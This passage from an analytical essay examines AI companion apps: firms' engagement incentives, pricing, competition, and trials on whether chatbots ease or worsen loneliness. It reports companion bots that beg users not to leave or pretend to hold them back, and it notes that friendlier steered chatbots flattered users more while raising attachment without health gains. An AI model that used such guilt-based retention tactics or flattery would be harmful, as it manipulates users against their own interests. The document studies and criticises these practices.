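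The user in this model knows their own weakness and stays away once a visit is not worth it. A naive user would keep coming back and end up worse off than if they had never visited. Moreishness is not always bad, though. A funnier companion may be both harder to leave and better company, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and value can then rise together for a while before diverging.

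This makes it hard to interpret companies' claims that they do not aim for time spent. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people left having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are probably a better measure than time spent, because people decide to come back when they are away from the conversation. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the thoughtful self makes that decision, but people also return out of habit.

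A company could also sincerely stop targeting time spent and still choose replies by another measure that rewards the same behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, point to research linking chatbots' flattery to training on user preferences. It would be more informative to know which metrics a company uses to decide whether to release a new version. Chai, at least, published its metrics, which were conversation length and then retention.

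### What an extra hour is worth to the company

When a user talks to a companion app for another hour, an app that carries advertising can show more adverts, and one that charges for extra messages or images can sell more of them. In both cases the company gains from the extra hour as long as the income exceeds the cost of computing.

Under a flat subscription, by contrast, another hour of use brings in no immediate revenue, and the company still has to pay to generate each reply. In any given month, it therefore makes the most money from subscribers who never log in. Computing costs do restrain companies. Irvine and colleagues found that drafting 16 replies at each turn instead of four would have lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but they stayed with four because of the computing bill and the delay.

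People who never log in tend to cancel their subscriptions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a subscription costs $10 a month and an hour of conversation costs the company five cents. The hour pays for itself if it raises the chance of one more renewal by half a percentage point. It may also supply training data, create chances to sell an upgrade, and add to a shared history that the user would lose by leaving.

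So a flat fee gives the company less reason to want long sessions, but still a strong reason to want attachment. The Chai results suggest that a company can increase attachment without making sessions much longer, since the reward model that avoided rejected replies raised retention by a quarter and conversation length by under 4%. For the user, that might mean a companion that is pleasant and easy to put down, or a stronger habit that costs the company little to serve.

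Flat fees look better in the model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), where companies choose how addictive to make a service. Making a service more addictive makes it less worth joining, but makes each further minute more attractive to people who have joined. Companies that earn money from attention make their services addictive to some degree whenever they have competitors. Companies that charge a flat fee don't make their services addictive at all, because that would only put customers off. But customers in the model decide only once whether to join, and they foresee what will happen, whereas real subscribers decide again every month, when they already have the habit. Even in the model, a fee doesn't always leave people better off, because under some conditions competition for attention forces companies to offer users more than competition on price does.

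Companies can also use prices to profit from naivety. Suppose a customer expects to buy five extra images a month but will buy thirty. When comparing apps, they will look closely at the monthly fee but hardly at the price per image, so a company can attract them with a low fee and make its profit on the images. In general, when a product is pleasant now but has drawbacks later, a company selling it to naive customers makes the most profit by charging more per unit than the unit costs to make. It also gains from automatic renewal, since these customers underestimate how long they will stay subscribed.

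Habit makes the pattern more pronounced. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, finds that the seller charges a fixed fee plus a price per unit to customers who know that using the product today will change their tastes. Customers who don't know this get what she calls a "bargain then rip-off" contract, which prices the first units below the cost of production and later ones above it. A companion app that gives away the first messages and charges for the rest would fit this description, but so would many products with an innocent free trial. Telling them apart would take data on what customers expected to spend.

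### Would competition correct this?

If people regret the hours they spend with an AI companion, another company could offer one that is easier to stop using. This is a good argument when users can see the difference before they choose.

Ichihashi and Kim show that competition can leave users worse off. It gives people an alternative to a service that treats them badly, which pushes addictiveness down, but it also makes companies compete for the same hours. If a person has little free time and would spend all of it on a single service anyway, a monopolist gains nothing by making that service more addictive. If a second company enters, each makes its service more addictive to take time from the other, and the user ends up worse off than under the monopoly. When people have plenty of time, competition leaves them better off, because a monopolist would make its service more addictive until it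 was barely worth joining.

Whether competition makes services more addictive also depends on how much addictive features cost to build. If they cost enough, competition has this effect no matter how much time people have. The companies would then earn more if they all agreed to limit these features, because each spends money on them mainly to win back users' time from the others.

Companion AI seems closer to the case in which competition does harm, because companions compete with video, games and one another for people's limited free time. In the model, however, people divide their time among several services. Ichihashi and Kim find that people who could join only one would choose a service with no addictive features. Someone who wants a single confidant is closer to that situation than someone who switches between video apps. They would still need to know in advance which companions had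 addictive features, and the month-long British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots suggests that a first session is a poor guide.

Competition is less likely to protect naive customers, who overestimate their own self-control. Heidhues and Kőszegi, in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, study lenders who compete for borrowers who favour immediate gratification. The loans have cheap basic terms and large penalties for late payment. Despite the competition, naive borrowers borrow too much and pay the penalties. A lender cannot easily attract them with a safer loan, because they do not think they need it. Similarly, users who are sure they will stop by ten would see a companion app that closes at eleven as a worse product.

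Some people know they need help, like the social media users who gave up money to keep their time limits. A company could build a business on customers like these, so competition may well serve them. Competition would do least for people who overuse a companion without expecting to.

### Does a bad reputation do the job?

In a fourth study, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell from a companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the bot begged the user not to leave and 74 when it pretended to hold them back. After the "one more thing" message it was 43, no worse than the neutral farewell. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but if people act on them, companies will learn to drop the tactics that people resent and keep the one that holds them longest.

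Companies may also get better at telling when customers are about to tire. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of addictive viewing, built mainly to help platforms and regulators reduce it. The paper adds that platforms could use the same mechanisms for growth, by scheduling content so that adults keep returning without reaching "the threshold of burnout". A company that did this would avoid the sudden collapse in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it would also lose the clearest warning that something was wrong.

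The fall of Character.AI might seem to show that reputation does restrain companies. Google hired its founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau). Lawsuits followed, including a January 2026 complaint in which the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accused the company of unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

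In early December the company named the winning bidders for its assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

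This judgment does not seem to have come from customers. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million accounts. Adults are expected to keep their characters and chat histories under the new owner, but the accounts of under-18s will not transfer. The buyer is paying $32 million, or about $1.50 an account.

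The business was also weak for reasons unrelated to its reputation. *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, a 2025 summary, put projected revenue at $50 million a year from 20 million monthly users, or $2.50 per user per year, and running costs at millions of dollars a month. High engagement does not guarantee a profit when every reply costs money. It is unclear how much of the failure came from these costs and how much from the legal trouble.

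Even if the lawsuits were decisive, they would do little to discourage ordinary overuse. The private suits allege that chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, injuries that courts can recognise and companies have reason to fear. An adult who loses an hour of sleep a night to a companion is unlikely to sue, and may keep paying for the subscription.

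## Does companion AI leave its users better or worse off?

Keeping people talking to a chatbot does them little harm if the conversations are good for them. People tend to feel less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than before, but randomised trials lasting two weeks or more have not shown that these conversations make them less lonely over time. In the largest trial, people who talked to AI about personal matters every day for a month were lonelier at the end than people who carried on as usual.

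### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence in favour of companions comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after:

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
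|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as the stranger, while the change with YouTube was not statistically significant. Each group had only 37 to 58 people because the researchers excluded the half of recruits who failed a comprehension question. The results held when the researchers included them.

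Most of the benefit seems to come from the chatbot's manner. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant using the same model but instructed to stay formal and stick to the task reduced it by only 2.1. People also rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, and the assistant 25.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. Each day, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness before and after, while 362 others only gave a rating. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, and conversations still reduced it on the seventh day. But most of each day's reduction had disappeared by the next session. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, by 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 points a day without it, perhaps because people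 found the daily check-in supportive.

The companion therefore seems to have provided the same brief relief each day without making people less lonely between conversations. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the week's effects as momentary. Brief relief is still valuable to a lonely person. It would leave them worse off only if the conversations made their loneliness worse in the long run or replaced something that would have eased it for longer.

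### Do long conversations make people lonely?

Shi and colleagues' figures on changing preferences come from a four-week ChatGPT experiment that also measured loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

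None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An early version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but that comparison adjusted for how long people talked, which undoes part of the randomisation. Voice users talked for about six minutes a day and text users for a little over four. Comparing two people who both talked for six minutes therefore compares an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, and that difference in keenness may affect the result more than the use of voice does.

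Whichever version they had, people who chose to talk for longer were lonelier by the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for where they had started. Because participants chose how long to talk, these results don't show that the extra time caused the worse outcomes. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, all because of the breakup. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not account for a breakup that happens later.

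The experiment also had few heavy users. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five the researchers had asked for, and nobody averaged more than 28. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but everyone was using a chatbot, so the experiment cannot establish whether it would have fallen without one.

Following people for longer can at least show which change tends to come first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, describes a study in which psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months. The study had more than 2,000 participants, according to Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who used chatbots for company were more likely to be lonely later.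 selfctrl's *can chatbots cure loneliness* reports that the second effect appeared four months later.

If both effects are real, they reinforce each other, much as a workaholic's neglected friendships make work more appealing. But a slow change, such as worsening depression or a failing marriage, could also increase chatbot use first and loneliness later. Folk and Dunn, quoted in PsyPost, urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

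### What happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues got around the problem of self-selection by varying the chatbot and leaving chance to decide who got which version. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. As such a model works out a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly, self-disclosing reply with a formal, impersonal one, and trained a further list of numbers, known as a steering vector, to tip the model from one kind of reply towards the other. If h is the model's activations at one layer and v is the vector, the steered model continues from:

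h + λv

The researchers set the dose, the multiplier λ, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Above zero, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. Below zero, it was reserved and businesslike. The researchers steered the chatbot this way, although a written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In tests, when asked to change style halfway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones moved by less than a quarter of a point.

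In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned one of the five versions to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later.

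People found the moderately friendly version, with λ at 0.5, the most engaging and likeable, while the friendliest version put some of them off. The friendly versions' early lead in engagement then shrank, as expected from the first-session figures. About half of this change occurred because people tired of the friendly versions, and the other half because they warmed to the distant ones. Friendly and distant versions scored about the same for helpfulness throughout, so the friendly versions lost appeal rather than usefulness.

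Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This distress was 6 points higher out of 100 with the friendly versions than with the distant ones. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

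Kirk and colleagues explain this by separating liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to continue it. Repetition can dull the pleasure without weakening the drive. They point out that novelty also fades in human relationships, but people in those relationships usually come to understand each other better. The coming loss of the chatbot may be a more ordinary explanation for part of the result. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week before participants lost access, and people can be sad when a routine ends even if they no longer much enjoy it.

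Participants showed other signs of attachment. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. Participants who had used the friendly versions rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used the distant ones, and emotional topics added 7.5 points. Neither difference was significant a month after a single conversation. This looks like habit formation, but it rests on what people said they would do, whereas the social media experiment measured what its participants did.

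The chatbot's memory made little difference to any of this, though a month may be too short for a shared history to matter.

### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

The researchers also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting changed over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of developing dependency in the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. But ratings vary from week to week, and if liking and wanting rose and fell at random, about a quarter of people would show this pattern. The 23.0% should therefore not be read as the share of people whom the chatbot made dependent.

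The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more person showed the dependency profile. The paper's odds ratio implies that about 25% of people showed it with the friendly versions and 21% with the distant ones, so most people who showed it with a friendly version would probably have done so with a distant one too. When the friendly chatbot also discussed emotional matters, as a companion would, one more person showed the profile for every 11 people, or about 27% against 18%. That is a large effect for a few minutes a day with an outdated model, but the profile is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis.

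The conversations did not make up for this by improving users' health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Friendliness had an estimated effect of 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health excludes a gain as large as the 0.09 from four weeks without Facebook. Friendly versions left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but that advantage also shrank over the month.

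The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's friendliness. People who discussed their emotional lives finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no better or worse off, while the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations leave people worse off less by harming them directly than by taking up time they could have spent on something better. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the comparison with people who had only one conversation is weaker than the others.

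The randomised comparison, between one chatbot and another, shows that making a chatbot friendlier increased attachment without improving participants' health, which matters for any rule on how companies may design these products. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 that produced the most attachment. Raising λ also made the chatbot much more likely to flatter users by agreeing with them, so participants may have been responding partly to flattery.

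### A month of personal conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half continued as usual, providing the comparison needed to measure the effect of the conversations. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365.

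The people who had the conversations rated them as pleasant. Yet compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family.

These harms may be small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) calculates that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice in their own life. Small effects would also fit the British trial, where the gap between emotional and political topics was about that size.

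The average effect may understate what the conversations did to people who had them. The plan was to compare everyone who received the instruction, including people who ignored it, with everyone who did not. Participants kept their own count of the days they complied, and the researchers never saw a conversation. According to the trial's registration, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), people in the control group could also go on using AI as usual. Many people must have followed the instruction, though, because it raised social and emotional use of AI substantially.

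Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues suggested two ways that pleasant conversations could leave people lonelier. Talking about personal matters every day might encourage people to dwell on their problems, or AI might take the place of human company. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second explanation, but Fréget told Osmonbekov that the first could lead to the second, since someone brooding over a grievance may be less inclined to go out or call somebody.

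The instruction itself could also be the cause. People told to examine their feelings and worries every day for a month might brood just as much with a notebook as with an AI. A comparison group that kept a diary would have helped to test this.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

A smaller trial did include a diary. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues recruited nearly 300 first-term university students, because many people are lonely at that stage. For two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a companion the researchers had designed to be an ideal friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

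UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after using the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but by day 15 only those who had texted another student were less lonely. A column in the newspaper Ara reports instead that loneliness fell somewhat in all three groups, and most among the students with a human partner. In both accounts, the chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, but there is no sign that it made students lonelier.

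The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and UBC News suggests that caring for someone else may be part of what makes people less lonely. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, followed by those with the chatbot, so at least in this setting, people did not prefer the option that helped them less.

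First-year students are surrounded by possible friends, so texting with a stranger could lead to meeting for coffee. A widower who rarely leaves home has fewer such chances, and his realistic alternative to a chatbot may be television. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This drop is hard to interpret on its own, because loneliness also fell among people in the week-long American experiment who only filled in a survey.

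### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The effect on loneliness was modest, with a regression estimate of −0.10, and was still present two weeks after they had gone back to AI, when the estimate was −0.16.

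These people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, which 84.4% named as their most frequent use, rather than as a friend. They reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, and paying more attention to those around them. Asking a colleague to check a spreadsheet may also lead to a chat about the colleague's weekend, which a person misses by asking ChatGPT instead.

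If ordinary assistance can make people lonelier because they no longer need to ask other people for help, a rule about companions or emotional conversations would not prevent that harm. But the result does not show that people would be better off without AI, because a loneliness scale does not measure what people lose by working more slowly for two weeks.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared and when they measured it:

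| Trial | Compared with | Measured | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, a week of companion sessions | no sessions | minutes after each session | lower |
| Students, two weeks with a companion | a one-sentence journal | day 15 | no clear difference |
| British adults, four weeks with a friendly chatbot | a distant chatbot | end of the month | no clear difference |
| French adults, four weeks of personal conversations | life as usual | end of the month | higher |
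| ChatGPT users, two weeks without AI | one day without AI | after two weeks | lower without AI |

The favourable results come from measuring loneliness soon after a conversation, and the unfavourable ones from measuring it weeks later. Both can be right, because a person can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month. For example, someone might talk to a chatbot each evening at the time they used to ring their sister. A survey half an hour later would record the relief, while a survey four weeks later might pick up the effect of the lost phone calls.

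The participants also differ from people who use companions by choice. In all of these trials, the researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot or stop using one. This makes the comparisons fair, but it means that many participants had no particular wish for an AI companion. People who seek one out may gain more from it. De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika reviews mentioning loneliness averaged 4.7 stars out of five, against 4.0 for the rest, although disappointed users may have left without writing a review. People who seek out a companion may also lose more, because they can talk for hours instead of being told to stop after ten minutes.

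The trials also tested different products. The French participants and the ChatGPT users had general assistants, while the British, American and student trials used chatbots that researchers had built with safety in mind. None of these trials assigned people to a commercial companion app tuned for retention. The researchers' chatbots did not role-play grabbing users by the arm to stop them leaving for bed. An app that does this might have worse effects, and so might one with a persona that a user has spent a year developing.

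### Did people misjudge the effect?

Even if AI conversations make people lonelier, the loneliness is an internality only to the extent that users fail to consider it when deciding how much to talk to the AI. The trials cannot show whether users make this mistake, because the participants did not choose how much to use the AI. The British participants were paid £12 an hour, so any who became lonelier may not have misjudged the chatbot.

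De Freitas and colleagues asked people to predict how a companion would make them feel, and found that they underestimated how much it would relieve their loneliness. Before a 15-minute conversation, people expected to score 43.6 on a measure of feeling lonely and disconnected, but afterwards they scored 34.5. In the week-long experiment, a separate group who only imagined the conversations predicted an average relief of 4.4 points, while people who had the conversations felt 5.9 points of relief. People who underestimate the relief may use companions too little, which would be an ignored benefit rather than an ignored harm.

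These predictions covered only the next few minutes, and people might make the opposite mistake about the next few months. Participants in the French trial had a pleasant conversation each day while their loneliness rose, so anyone who judged the habit by how the conversations felt would have misjudged it. The loss was also hard to trace, since a person who eats dinner alone on Thursday cannot easily tell whether Tuesday's chat was the cause.

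That makes a misjudgement plausible, but the trial was not designed to detect one. Fréget and colleagues planned to ask participants how much money they would want to give up AI for a week, but not how lonely they expected to feel after 28 days of conversations, which would have taken one more question at the start.

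## How can beneficial use be told from compulsive use?

Use is compulsive when a person would have chosen in advance to prevent it and also has difficulty controlling it. Someone who regrets a late night with a chatbot, but could easily have gone to bed, has only made a bad choice. A person can also be attached to a companion, and heartbroken at losing it, without using it compulsively, if they have no wish to use it less.

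Two invented people, Ruth and Adam, each talk to a companion AI for three hours a day. Ruth is 71 and housebound with a lung disease. She talks to hers in the afternoon, sleeps well and would not change how she uses it. Adam is 29. He starts at eleven at night, means to stop at midnight and carries on until two. He is often late for work and has deleted the app four times. A rule that treats them alike will either take away company that Ruth values or do nothing for Adam.

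### Hours of use

Companies already record hours of use, so a regulator could easily use that measure, but it cannot distinguish Ruth from Adam. Hours may also be a poor guide to who feels they have a problem. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used one several times a day, and the rest several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not clearly differ. A warning that appears after a long session would therefore not have singled out the dependent users. The pattern may differ for companion AI, since only five of the 74 used a chatbot for anything like companionship.

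What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 American adults a year after they took part in an experiment on emotional uses of AI. People who had originally said they used AI for company scored higher on problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties statistically accounted for 77% of that link. In a separate calculation, frequency of use accounted for 22%.

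But the researchers measured purpose and problems in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. The result is also partly circular, because the questionnaire they adapted counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use. People who use AI to manage their feelings therefore score higher almost by definition, and a company that flagged emotional use would flag Ruth.

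### What people want, expect and do

A more direct method is to ask people how much they would like to use the product. When Allcott and colleagues asked smartphone users this, about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Ruth would say three hours is right, and Adam might say one.

People lose nothing by answering such questions inaccurately, so they may say whatever sounds responsible. Shame could distort companion users' answers further. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term companion users, one of whom had received death threats after posting a screenshot of a conversation. Someone treated like that might understate how much they want to use a companion, or deny a problem they have.

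Researchers can learn more by asking people in advance how much they would like to use the companion next week and how much they expect to, then recording how much they actually use it. Suppose Adam would like to use his for one hour a day, expects to use it for two and a half, and uses it for three. The hour and a half between what he would like and what he expects is a self-control problem he knows about, and the extra half-hour is naivety, because he underestimated the problem.

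Checking only whether people exceed their own forecasts would miss most compulsive use. The researchers estimate that people in the social media experiment foresaw three-quarters of the temptation they later felt. Adam, who has tried and failed to quit four times, may predict his week perfectly. Forecasts can also be wrong for innocent reasons. Ruth may talk to her companion for five hours on a day when her daughter cancels a visit. Repeated errors in the same direction are therefore better evidence of compulsion than one wrong forecast.

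### Paying for a limit

Giving up money to have one's own access restricted, as many of the social media users did, is stronger evidence of wanting to cut down than simply saying so. Allcott and colleagues also had participants choose between a fixed payment and the bonus for cutting down, and 24% said they valued the bonus more because it would give them an incentive to use the apps less. Demand for restrictions, demand for the bonus and higher scores on questions about addiction tended to occur in the same people, which suggests that the measures pick up the same underlying problem.

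People can still buy protection they do not need. In *Too much commitment?*, Ek and Samahita (2023) gave people a tedious online task while tempting them with YouTube videos. Participants could pay to have the videos removed, but paying only made removal likely. This let the researchers compare what people had offered to pay with what they actually lost when faced with the temptation, and a significant share had offered too much. Others may accept a limit because they are confused or want to please the researcher. Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants kept using limits for 12 weeks, which is hard to explain by confusion.

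The opposite error is probably more serious, because people who do not foresee their own temptation will pay nothing to restrain it. Demand also depends on how researchers present the limits. Before the social media experiment, nearly a quarter of participants were interested in limiting their apps, but 89% of those offered the tool set a meaningful limit after a survey guided them through it. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) found that about 25% of players used voluntary limits. Low take-up therefore does not prove that the other users are content.

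No study of companion users appears to have measured demand for commitment, either by offering them limits or asking what they would pay for them. The nearest evidence is informal. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) describes teenagers asking one another how to quit or cut down, and suggests that these teenagers would welcome usage tracking or personal limits. Deleting the app, as Adam does, is also a commitment device, but a weak one because he can reinstall it in a minute.

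### Addiction scales and harm in daily life

Psychologists usually measure compulsive use with questionnaires. Many draw on six signs of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood, satisfies them only in ever larger amounts (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of their life, and resumes after attempts to cut down (relapse).

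Ruth would show several of these signs. She thinks about her companion a good deal, feels better after talking to it and would be miserable without it. If asked whether she had lost touch with friends, she might say yes, although the cause was her illness. Suh and colleagues cite some critics of the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", who argue that heavy use should not count as a disorder without evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily functioning.

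Addiction scales can count too many people or too few. In Allcott and colleagues' survey on phone use, 84% of people often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction and 41% had at least one more severe sign, yet only 19% thought their phone made their life worse. In Milton and colleagues' survey, young adults who called themselves dependent tended to disagree with the statements on existing addiction scales. They described handing over schoolwork, decisions and difficult conversations to a chatbot, and feeling their own abilities fade. One programmer noticed their coding skills weakening after months of mostly reviewing chatbot-written code. Such dependence could well be an internality without necessarily being compulsive.

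Individual questions may therefore be more useful than the total score. Suh and colleagues left out two of the original scale's eleven statements because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics. One was about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable. The other, about failed attempts to cut down, is the closest of the eleven to the definition of compulsive use. Scores on the remaining nine were low, averaging 1.62 out of 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint.

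Evidence of harm in daily life, such as lost sleep or missed work, distinguishes Ruth from Adam well, but only if the companion caused the harm. People with insomnia may talk to a chatbot at two in the morning because they are already awake. Records of Adam's sleep from before he installed the app, or from a month without it, would help show whether the app is keeping him awake.

### What changes over time

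In the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Comparing wanting with liking is most informative while the habit is forming. After two years, Adam's ratings may have settled, and Ruth may simply be past the excitement of her first month. The comparison is also too noisy to diagnose one person, so it is better suited to evaluating different versions of a chatbot.

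Giving up the companion for a while is a stronger test, provided the break is long enough. On the third day, Adam may be irritable and Ruth lonely, and both will look dependent. After a month, Adam may be sleeping properly while Ruth is still lonely. Each could then choose how much to use the companion, knowing what life is like with and without it. Adam might choose an hour a day or nothing, and Ruth would probably go back to three hours.

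The closest evidence so far is the two-week break in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, but the participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, and an average improvement doesn't rule out that some people got worse. It would also be cruel to take away a housebound woman's main company for a month to find out whether she needs it. It would be better to study volunteers who are already thinking of quitting.

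| Test | Ruth | Adam | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | 3 | 3 | No |
| Ideal hours a day | 3 | 1 | Yes, if they answer frankly |
| Use above own forecast | Occasionally | Perhaps never | No |
| Paying for a limit | Would need paying to accept one | Would probably pay | Yes, if he foresees the temptation |
| Wanting rises as liking falls | Unclear | Unclear | Not after years of use |
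| Total score on an addiction scale | Fairly high | High | Poorly |
| Failed attempts to stop, harm from use | Neither | Both | Yes |
| Choice after a month's break | Returns to 3 hours | Chooses less | Yes |

Adam is an easy case because he already knows he has a problem. A year earlier, he might have named three hours as his ideal and refused to pay for a limit. The problem would then have shown only in his sleep, his lateness or the effects of a break. Adam's use also isn't all compulsive. His first hour may be worth as much to him as Ruth's is to her, and the problem is the two hours after midnight. A good test would identify unwanted hours instead of sorting people into addicts and everyone else.

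### Would users want the feature removed?

Investigating each user closely is expensive and intrusive. In their June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing between features instead. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. They call a feature merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so usage data alone is not enough to tell them apart.

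*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2026) describes how each short video on social media requires such a small commitment that people keep agreeing to one more, and end up watching for much longer than they would have planned. Researchers could therefore test the effect of clip length. A chatbot's reply usually takes even less time than a clip, so the same mechanism might operate in conversation.

Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction between beneficial and compulsive use. An experiment on companions could begin with several thousand adult users and three features: memory of past conversations, simulated affection, and unprompted messages. Researchers would switch each feature on or off at random for each person, which makes eight versions. After three weeks, they would reverse each person's settings for another three weeks, so that everyone used the companion with and without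 each feature.

Next, participants would choose their settings for another three weeks, starting the following Monday, and state how much money they would give up to get each one. The researchers would carry out some of these choices, so that people had a reason to answer honestly, and leave others unfulfilled at random, as in the experiment by Ek and Samahita. They could then compare people who got the settings they asked for with people who asked for the same settings but did not get them.

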